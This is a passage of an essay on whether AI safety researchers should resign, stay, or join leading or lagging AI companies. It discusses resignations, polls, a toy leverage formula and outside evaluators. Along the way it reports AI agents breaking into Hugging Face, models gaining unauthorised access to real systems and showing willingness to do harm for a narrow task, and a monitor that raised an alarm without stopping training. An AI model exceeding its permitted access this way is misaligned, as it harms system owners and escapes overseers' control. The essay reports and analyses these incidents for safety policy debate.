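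A fairer criticism is that the posts contained very few requests to the companies. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do. He did suggest that agreements between American companies were now more realistic, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He also urged researchers to "call for different conditions", which is a request for voice rather than more resignations. But no company could have responded to these posts by changing one particular practice, as OpenAI did to Kokotajlo.

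### What led to the September calls for a slowdown

Less than a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The timing alone does not show that Coxon persuaded the four chief executives.

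The order of events makes this unlikely. The table draws on Nolan, paddo, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI discloses this and pauses parts of its model development |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
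| Late August | METR's investigation shows that the break-in was worse than OpenAI had first suggested |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and describes it as a "generational leap" |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes an essay on the need to slow down |
| Early September, after Pachocki's essay | Coxon resigns |
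| 12 September | Amodei's essay appears; Altman promises independent evaluators lasting access |
| 13 September | Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon |

Much of what people might credit to Coxon had already happened. Altman had said soon after the Hugging Face break-in that the world might need to slow down, and more than a thousand employees had asked for tools to make that possible. Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei's essay opened with self-improving AI and the break-in. A few days would also have been little time to write such an essay and line up three competitors, though nobody outside the companies knows when Amodei began.

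The break-in is the best single explanation. It preceded all the statements, several of them mention it, and executives could not dismiss it as speculation. GPT-6 Astra probably added to the worry by showing how fast capabilities were growing. Two days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI announced that an even stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Some effects can be attributed to Coxon with more confidence. Hubinger and Marks were answering him, and Amodei was asked about him. Joe Benton, a former colleague of theirs, wrote that Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned. Coxon probably also made it more awkward for Amodei to stay silent. But the resignation seems to have hastened events more than it caused them.

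Any effect on what the companies do is even harder to find. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company that calls for everyone to slow down commits itself to very little until someone else agrees. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had required no sacrifice and changed nothing, probably too harsh a verdict after one day. Still, OpenAI had begun training its next model while its executives were publicly expressing concern. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had been trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

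### Did Coxon change public opinion?

Several polls in September found that most Americans feared AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared about a week after Coxon resigned. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll. Readers might infer from the timing that the resignation had frightened people.

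But most Americans were already worried. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 63% thought AI would probably escape human control and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The rise from that 53% to 63% over the next eleven months may not be real, because a person can fear that AI could end humanity without thinking it likely. Even if it is real, the Hugging Face break-in also happened in those months.

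In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, a still higher figure. People admit more readily to being concerned about something than to expecting it, so this figure is no evidence of a further rise.

Longer trends suggest that politics affects public concern about AI more than any one resignation does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

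To measure Coxon's effect on public opinion, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after he resigned. Even a large effect might not show up. If a fifth of American adults saw his posts and one in ten of those changed their minds, that would be about five million people, but it would move a national poll by only two percentage points. The margin of error with 1,770 respondents is slightly larger than that.

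Coxon clearly drew attention to the subject, which can matter even if it changes no one's mind, because politicians respond to what people are talking about. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warnings of AI's own builders when he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo, he was already drafting it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which seems closer to Amodei's position than to a ban.

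### What leavers can reveal

Public resignations are most useful when they tell outsiders something they could not have found out otherwise, but many do not. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its contract with the Pentagon because she thought surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to The Decoder. The contract was already public, and OpenAI defended it. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would break its promises about advertising (Tech Brew, 2026), but this was a prediction, which OpenAI could deny.

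Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, published in October 2026, argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and fixing the problems that emerge. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to take the sort of precautions normal in aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted better evidence that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

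Outsiders could have made that argument, but not with some of the details in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay. According to this account, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but didn't shut the model down, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

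A regulator can use information like this to ask for the records of that training run, or to require alarms that stop a model automatically. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in much more general terms that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Nobody has reported that the essay changed how the company responds to alarms, and Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

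Someone who resigns can usually make such disclosures only once, and the information soon goes out of date because the industry trains new models every few months. Robinson could describe OpenAI's alarms as they were in the summer of 2026, but he will not know whether they work in 2027 unless someone inside the company tells him. An employee who stays keeps learning, but most of what they learn does not leave the company.

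### What people do after leaving

Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. Some accounts of Coxon's resignation wrongly count Benton among the employees who stayed. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he expects no political will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He wants companies to report near misses and their progress towards self-improving AI, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

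Hubinger used to be Benton's manager, and the two seem to agree about the danger. Hubinger stayed and Benton left, so their choices must have depended on something else, perhaps on where each thought he could do the most. Benton's reasoning would apply to any frontier company. He thinks competition makes them all spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On that view, the most valuable work affects all the companies at once, and an evaluator is a better place to do it.

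How much someone adds at METR depends on who would otherwise have done the job, as it does at a company, though Benton also brings knowledge of how safety teams at AI companies work. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and METR could investigate the break-in because OpenAI granted it.

Paul Christiano's career shows how much someone who leaves an AI company can eventually achieve. He led alignment research at OpenAI until he left in 2021. He then founded the research organisation from which METR later grew, and later led safety work at the American government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the committee with the final say over safety decisions. This gives him more formal authority over OpenAI's models than most of the safety researchers who stayed. His case is exceptional, and it would be a mistake to plan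 a resignation on the assumption of being invited back.

Other people who leave contribute much less to safety. Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Many move to a competitor, as most of the researchers and engineers who recently left Google DeepMind did. Leaving may do a lot of good or almost none, depending on what the person does next, so someone deciding whether to resign should compare staying with a particular next job.

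### The people who remain

The most serious argument against resigning is that it removes the people most likely to object. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety staff think its next release is too early, and ten of those 40 say so. If 20 of the 40 resign and only four of their 20 replacements share their view, 24 worried people remain. If the same proportion speak up, the number objecting falls from ten to six.

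But a resignation can also change the rate at which the remaining staff speak out. If the departures persuade 42% of the remaining 24 to speak, the company again faces ten objectors. Coxon's resignation had a very favourable ratio of people speaking out to people leaving, since one recent recruit left and at least two senior colleagues spoke out. The OpenAI departures of 2024 look much worse, because at least ten researchers left, several of them senior, and took much of the company's experience in long-term safety with them.

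OpenAI's safety teams have certainly not had a settled life since then. The Next Web lists the teams that OpenAI has closed:

| Team | When it closed | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike had resigned |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam stayed and became "chief futurist" |

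Some departures led to others. One policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that Brundage's exit and the closure of the team had made working from outside seem more effective. In 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left, and the company moved safety work closer to its research division.

This pattern is consistent with the objection, but it does not show that the resignations caused the closures. Superalignment's requests for computing power had been failing before its leaders left, so they left partly because the team was already weak. Mission Alignment closed even though its leader stayed. A company can also reduce internal criticism by dismissing staff. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

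Reorganisation is also not always a retreat. OpenAI said the 2026 change would bring a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", and it had an experienced insider ready to run safety systems in the interim. Safety staff who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems earlier than a separate team would, but may also find it harder to disagree with those colleagues. Outsiders cannot yet tell which effect is larger at OpenAI.

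There is some sign that concerned researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. By a rough count, Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some of that difference probably comes from years of safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, though the two companies may always have attracted different people.

Even so, some OpenAI employees were willing to object in 2026, two years after the largest wave of safety resignations, when they challenged its president's political donations and its position on the Illinois bill. They might have won more if Leike and the others had stayed. But many of the employees who objected were not safety staff, and a company can lose most of a safety team and still employ researchers who will argue with its executives.

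## Whether one more safety researcher has more leverage at a laggard or a leader

One more person willing to object may do the most good at a company that has hardly any, if safety suffers most when a company loses its last few. But a company may have few safety staff because its managers don't want more, and in that case a newcomer will struggle to change anything. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The debate consists mostly of arguments between researchers, several of whom work at the companies being debated.

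### The case for the laggard

A dangerous AI system can come from any company able to build one, however careful the others are. A laggard with very capable models may therefore account for a large part of the total risk. It also has more room to improve, much as dirty companies had far larger impact elasticities than clean ones. If only a few people there work on safety, some obvious problems probably remain. The first measures tend to be the cheapest, so managers with little interest in safety might still allow them.

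This does not apply to every laggard. A careless company with weak models adds little to the risk, so its neglect of safety is not enough reason to join.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes what a very small safety team might achieve. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, imagines a rushing company that talks about the dangers of AI but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own systems might work against it. Ten of its employees do take this seriously, but they cannot stop a release, and they keep their jobs only as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

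But many AI companies still work like start-ups, where people who want to do something can often just do it. Shlegeris imagines the ten with about 3% of the company's computing power and concludes that "ten is much better than zero". He thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful and chose measures that used little computing power and didn't get in their colleagues' way. They could also gather evidence of danger, which might persuade managers to do more.

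Far more worried people would be outside such a company than inside it, and Shlegeris wants those outsiders to prepare research that the ten could use immediately. So someone who turns down a job at the laggard can still help the people who took one.

In the comments on the post, Shlegeris said he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people will already try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so he thinks one more adds far less. He still saw a case for working there, particularly for someone whose research other companies could use.

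Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* had earlier made a similar argument about two leading companies. Google DeepMind has a lot of talent and owns its computers, so it might end up with the most capable models. Anthropic rents its computers, and Xu worried that a supplier might start a competing project and stop renting to it. Yet safety researchers find Anthropic a more pleasant place to work, which could draw them there even if they would do more good at Google DeepMind. Xu had also heard second-hand that many of them joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

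The point about computers has weakened. By October 2026 Anthropic had deals for $500 billion of computing power and a team designing its own chips, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Crowding may have got worse, since Anthropic has been attracting many of Google DeepMind's departing staff, though nobody has published a separate figure for safety researchers. Xu's argument is a good reason to consider the second or third most popular employer, but a much weaker reason to join xAI, where managers may be far less receptive.

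### What ten people could get done

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Shlegeris that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making someone else's work harder. To add a check to a system that already works, the team needs other people to explain the system, approve the change and repair whatever it breaks. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting busy people. Shah allowed that checks that run after the fact might cause so little trouble that the company would keep them, especially if it also found the results useful.

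Shah also thought 3% of the computing power was too much to expect. Ten people out of a thousand researchers are 1% of the staff, and managers who see little value in their work will give them less than their share, perhaps 0.3%. He thought they could still do useful work with that. Another commenter pointed out that 3% of a modern company's total computing power could exceed what OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly failed to deliver.

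The reply to Shah was that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Both sides may be right about different companies. A small team at a young start-up may need only a few people to agree, while at Meta it would have to deal with far more departments. Shah thought poor communication was normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people.

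Who the ten are also matters. Shah thought that ten very well-chosen safety researchers might achieve something, but that ten picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much. A defender of the argument agreed that at least some of them would need hustle and political skill that are unusual in the field. This weakens the case for joining a laggard, because people with those skills are also the most likely to have an offer from a leader.

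A failed attempt could do lasting damage. One commenter worried that a company might conclude that people who fear AI are always causing problems, and stop hiring them. It might also restrict its most advanced project to a small trusted group that excludes the safety team. Research showing that its models are dangerous might never be published, although managers might also ignore such research from outsiders.

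Even a safety team that gets its way may ask for the wrong things. A former OpenAI employee in the discussion thought it very hard to know which safety policies a company should adopt now, and admitted that many policies safety people had pushed for, including some they had pushed for themselves, were mostly for show. Better security was the clearest exception. A laggard's tiny team has fewer people to catch such mistakes.

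Xu's critics mostly argued that Anthropic was easier to influence because Google DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic. One guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power. Strong researchers may also achieve more together, because they learn from each other and catch each other's errors. If so, the thirtieth good researcher on a team can add more than the third, whereas the case for joining a laggard depends on the third adding more.

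Another critic had spent tens of hours learning about both companies' cultures and trying to influence them. This critic judged that Google DeepMind could not be fixed, and that Anthropic was below the standard the world needs but close enough to reach it. The critic thought getting one company to that standard was worth more than slightly improving several, but admitted finding it hard to explain why one good company would matter so much. Such a company could set an example or show regulators what is possible, but the rest of the industry could ignore it.

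Other participants defended Google DeepMind, noting that it had published more about international coordination and that its leader, Demis Hassabis, had supported a shared research centre modelled on CERN. Some of them worked there and were openly recruiting. Their knowledge of the company is useful, but they had an obvious interest in the answer.

### An invented example

A rough formula helps to show which of these disagreements matter most:

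leverage ≈ *r* × *p* / *n*

Here *r* is the company's share of the total risk from frontier AI, *p* is the chance that it adopts what its safety staff recommend, and *n* is the number of safety staff it already has. In the earlier definition of leverage, *r* replaces the weight and *p*/*n* replaces the difference one person makes to the company's conduct.

Dividing by *n* assumes diminishing returns, so that growing from 10 safety staff to 20 at a given company is worth about as much as growing from 100 to 200. The scores have no useful unit, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

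Suppose a leader accounts for 40% of the risk, has 200 safety staff and has a 60% chance of adopting their recommendations. One more researcher there scores 0.40 × 0.60 / 200 = 0.0012. Suppose a laggard accounts for 15% of the risk, has ten safety staff and has a 10% chance of adopting their recommendations. One more researcher there scores 0.15 × 0.10 / 10 = 0.0015, which is 25% more, so the researcher should join the laggard even though it will probably ignore the advice.

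That conclusion is fragile. The leader comes out ahead if the laggard's chance of adoption is below 8% or its share of the risk is below 12%, and nobody can tell a company with a 10% chance of adoption from one with 7%. Hiring also changes the answer. The laggard is the better choice for the first three newcomers, but once it has 13 safety staff, the next person would have more leverage at the leader. Advice to join laggards could therefore stop being right once 20 readers have followed it.

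| Assumption changed | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| Laggard's chance of adoption is 5% | 0.0012 | 0.00075 |
| Laggard already has 15 safety staff | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Only half the leader's safety staff work on catastrophic risks | 0.0024 | 0.0015 |
| The next applicant would do 80% of the work at the leader, 30% at the laggard | 0.00024 | 0.00105 |

The last row adjusts for replaceability, using the two rates from the earlier example of faults found before a release. This adjustment makes the largest difference. The laggard's score is now more than four times the leader's, and would stay higher until the laggard's chance of adoption fell to about 2%.

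There is some reason to think the difference in replaceability is real. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote before joining a frontier company's safety team, notes that far more people want such jobs than the companies can hire. The most admired company presumably has the most applicants. But a good candidate who loses the place at a leader will often do safety work somewhere else, so the person who takes it displaces less safety work than the table suggests. The laggard may also have no other plan to fill the post, in which case the newcomer's whole contribution would be additional.

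The formula treats the chance of adoption as fixed, but the purpose of voice is to change it. A researcher could add as much as the laggard's entire score by raising that chance by less than 0.4 percentage points at the leader, compared with a full percentage point at the laggard. So a persuasive researcher may have more leverage where the risk is greatest, even if the company already listens fairly well.

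### When a few people achieve nothing

The result changes again if a safety team needs a critical mass. Suppose the laggard ignores its safety staff until it has 15 of them, and then has a 10% chance of adopting their advice. One person who joins the existing ten achieves nothing, but five who join together produce a benefit of 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. That is 0.003 each, two and a half times what each would add at the leader.

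Someone deciding alone has to guess what others will do. Joining makes the difference only if exactly four others join too, because with fewer the team stays too small and with more it would have reached 15 anyway. The laggard is then the better choice only if the chance of exactly four others joining is above 8%. Five friends can avoid this guesswork by agreeing to apply together, just as pledges can protect people who want to resign together, but the laggard would still have to hire all five.

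A researcher's leverage also depends on how a company's safety work fits together. One reply to Xu contrasted "O-ring" and "Swiss cheese" processes. In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one weak part is enough to cause disaster. In a Swiss cheese process, each layer of protection has holes, but harm gets through only if the holes line up.

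Suppose five teams protect each company. Each team succeeds 80% of the time at the leader and 50% of the time at the laggard, and a new researcher raises one team's rate by ten percentage points. If all five teams have to succeed, the researcher raises the leader's chance of avoiding disaster from 33% to 37%, but the laggard's only from 3.1% to 3.8%. If one team's success is enough, the researcher lowers the laggard's chance of disaster from 3.1% to 2.5%, while the leader's is already about 0.03% and can barely fall.

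Improving one weak part of a neglected system does little good when the other parts also have to work. Real companies probably have problems of both kinds. Protecting a model's weights from theft is closer to the O-ring case, since a thief needs only one way in. Reviewing releases that several people check is closer to the Swiss cheese case, and a researcher who does this will usually add more at a company without those other reviewers.

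### The case for joining neither

Joe Rogero, a critic of the industry, always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier AI company. He thinks the companies mainly produce research that brings dangerous AI closer, and that most of their safety work either helps with this or excuses it. He believes one more researcher won't change that, because the pressure to keep building is too strong and many safety-minded people at OpenAI have already tried.

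Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, has asked people who already work at frontier AI companies to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He does not judge those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are failing to slow a dangerous race. He also rejects each company's claim that it has to win because it alone would use the technology morally.

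Bengio offers these researchers another place to work. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His appeal is therefore more practical than a general call to resign, but it is also a recruitment pitch. The value of joining depends on whether LawZero's approach works and whether any frontier AI developer would adopt it in time.

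A similar argument broke out in 2024 over the job board run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A critic wanted the board to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, which they considered manipulative and reckless, but thought the case against advertising Anthropic's jobs was weaker. An earlier complaint was that the board's hand-picked jobs included IT support and product engineering roles that had little to do with safety.

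The head of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence in its priorities. The board would now list only OpenAI jobs in information security and direct safety work. 80,000 Hours held that people in these jobs could still do good even if they had little power, and that a listing was not an endorsement. Critics replied that readers would see it as one regardless. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) summarised the organisation's overall view as "it's complicated", depending on the role, the type of work and the company.

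Three harms came up repeatedly in these arguments, and they bear differently on leaders and laggards.

#### Faster capabilities

Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Rogero's example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much easier to sell. A critic of the OpenAI listings added that a company can shift a safety job towards capabilities without announcing it. Each new task looks close enough to safety that refusing seems unreasonable, and eventually the employee asks whether the work could ever help with safety instead of whether it is the best way to help.

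The usual answer is that one person makes little difference to the speed of a large company. If one of a thousand researchers speeds up a year's work by a thousandth, the next model arrives about nine hours earlier, and somebody else would probably have done much of that work. This is a fair answer for an ordinary researcher but a poor one for someone who might invent a technique the whole industry adopts.

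Some people at leading companies also argue that a careful company should be stronger. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that this can't be true of every company at once. Safety staff at a laggard can hardly use the argument, because helping a careless company catch up would make things worse. So they have more reason to choose work that does little for the product, such as security or testing for dangerous abilities.

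#### Borrowed respectability

Safety-washing is probably a worse problem at a laggard, where one famous researcher might be the only evidence that the company cares about safety. A leader with 200 safety staff gains little credibility from hiring one more.

Bargaining before joining is part of the answer. Someone whose reputation is valuable to a company can ask for the right to publish, a reporting line to a senior executive or a promise of outside testing, and can turn the job down if the company refuses. Others have less to bargain with, but they can decline to appear in publicity. Neither precaution helps much if the mere existence of a safety team impresses politicians.

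Working at an AI company could also damage the researcher's reputation. Xu warned that after a disaster short of extinction, people might see former AI company staff as corrupted, much as some climate campaigners view people who worked for oil companies, even those who tried to cut emissions. A commenter replied by naming three researchers who had moved from AI companies to respected non-profit or government jobs, including Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Those moves came before any such disaster, so they can't settle whether Xu is right.

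#### Shifting values

People tend to adopt the views of those around them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that this can happen too slowly to notice, and that owning company shares also gives staff a financial reason to be optimistic. One participant in the 80,000 Hours dispute described a friend who had joined OpenAI after a lot of soul-searching, convinced that the work was good. A few months after leaving, the friend was horrified by concerns they had earlier dismissed.

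Bengio says he similarly believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, even though he was a university professor. Leaving a company removes the shares and some of the social pressure, but people still want to think well of their own work, so someone at LawZero or METR may also come to overrate what their employer achieves.

A researcher's views can also change because colleagues know more. Samuel Marks wrote that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried than junior ones, which is hard to explain if the company steadily talks people out of their fears. The more worried people may stay longer, though. Before starting, a researcher can guard against drift by writing down what would make them leave and giving the list to a friend outside the industry. This works only if the friend is willing to bring up the list and the researcher has enough savings to quit.

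#### Witnesses inside the company

Many people defend these jobs by saying that someone should be there to raise the alarm, but Rogero doubts that a newcomer could. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an expert may not convince a politician. People waiting for an unmistakable sign of danger may therefore wait too long.

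These objections are more convincing against taking a junior job only to watch than against staying in a senior one. Robinson's account of alarm that built slowly at OpenAI gave outsiders details they could investigate, though it revealed no single decisive danger. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 also suggests that people with access can lose it suddenly, so planning to wait until the last moment to sound the alarm would be risky.

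### How good the leader is

The argument against joining a leader depends on the assumption that the leader's existing staff have the important problems under control. METR, an independent evaluator, tested that assumption at Anthropic, the highest-rated company.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as low. METR reviewed that rating on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher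 risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

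This weakens the claim that a leader has no use for more safety staff. A company that is safe mainly because its models are limited will need people to build better safeguards as the models improve. The figure of 200 safety staff at the leader in the invented example may also mislead, because many of them could work on something other than the problem METR found. If only 100 work on catastrophic risks, one more researcher has clearly more leverage at the leader than at the laggard.

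Other evidence supports this. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these and a fourth incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company deserves credit for admitting this. But according to the list Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic had also written to Congress blaming such incidents on a misconfiguration rather than the models' goals, and later walked that back.

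The list's author, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, was asking what kind of company Anthropic really is. Dario Amodei replied that some of the items were mistakes, but that Anthropic had also made sacrifices for safety over the same period. He mentioned strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's SB 53 when regulation was politically risky. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, and describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. A record of such sacrifices is probably the best available evidence that a company might make another, and no laggard has a comparable public record.

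METR's later work also shows how much an outsider can do. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic kept no veto over METR's published risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November and based on much more access to internal data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

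Few employees could publish a finding like that about their own company. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

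An evaluator has some of an employee's knowledge and some of an outsider's freedom, but can do the job only if the company grants access. A laggard that publishes little about its own testing may not grant it unless the law requires it to. Without that access, staff are almost the only people who can see what happens inside.

### Which conditions favour which choice

The type of work makes a large difference. Security work suits a laggard unusually well, because even a careless company doesn't want competitors to steal its models. Pre-release testing may also suit a laggard if the law or the company's customers require it. Long-term research that needs many colleagues and a lot of computing power suits a leader better. Someone whose "safety" job would mostly be improving the product should probably join neither.

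A senior person has more reason to consider a laggard than a recent graduate does, because a senior person can negotiate terms, choose what to work on and get a meeting with the people who decide. A recent graduate at a laggard may have nobody to learn from, and will mostly speed up whatever the team is already doing. At a leader, they would learn faster and could move to a laggard or an evaluator later. The option to move later matters less to a graduate who expects the most dangerous systems within a year or two, since there may be no time for a second job.

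Temperament matters because researchers have leverage only while they stay at the company. According to Shlegeris, most of the people he had talked to who left an AI company over how cautious it was had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. In the invented example, the laggard's advantage disappears if the researcher would stay there less than 80% as long as at the leader. Many excellent researchers are poorly suited to a laggard, because the job suits people who can lose most arguments without becoming bitter or agreeable and who enjoy the politics of getting a small thing done.

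Freedom to publish helps the case for the leader most, because research done there also reduces the risk from other companies if they adopt it. In the invented example, a researcher has as much leverage at the leader as at the laggard if the companies responsible for the other 60% of the risk have a 10% chance of adopting what the leader publishes. But leaders do not always allow this freedom, and it varies between teams. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, generally did not collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team collaborated more widely. An applicant can ask the team what it has published in the past year and what the company stopped it from publishing.

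At a laggard, freedom to speak after leaving may matter more than freedom to publish, because a researcher who fails to change the company can still tell others what happened. A mandatory non-disparagement agreement removes much of the value of trying to change the company from inside.

Work outside the companies suits people whose main skill is policy, and researchers with an unusual idea that no manager would approve. Much important safety research began outside the companies. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, before any frontier company took it up. Rogero also argues that anyone good enough for a frontier company to hire could already do good research elsewhere. This is true of a lot of research, but some research needs access to models the companies have not released.

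Before choosing a laggard, an applicant could ask its current safety staff to name one thing they changed in the past year over somebody's objection. If they can, the chance that the company will adopt a safety proposal is clearly above zero, and the applicant can ask who agreed to the change and whether that person is still there. If they can't, the applicant would need some other reason to expect to do better, such as a new chief executive, a new law or several colleagues who have agreed to join too.
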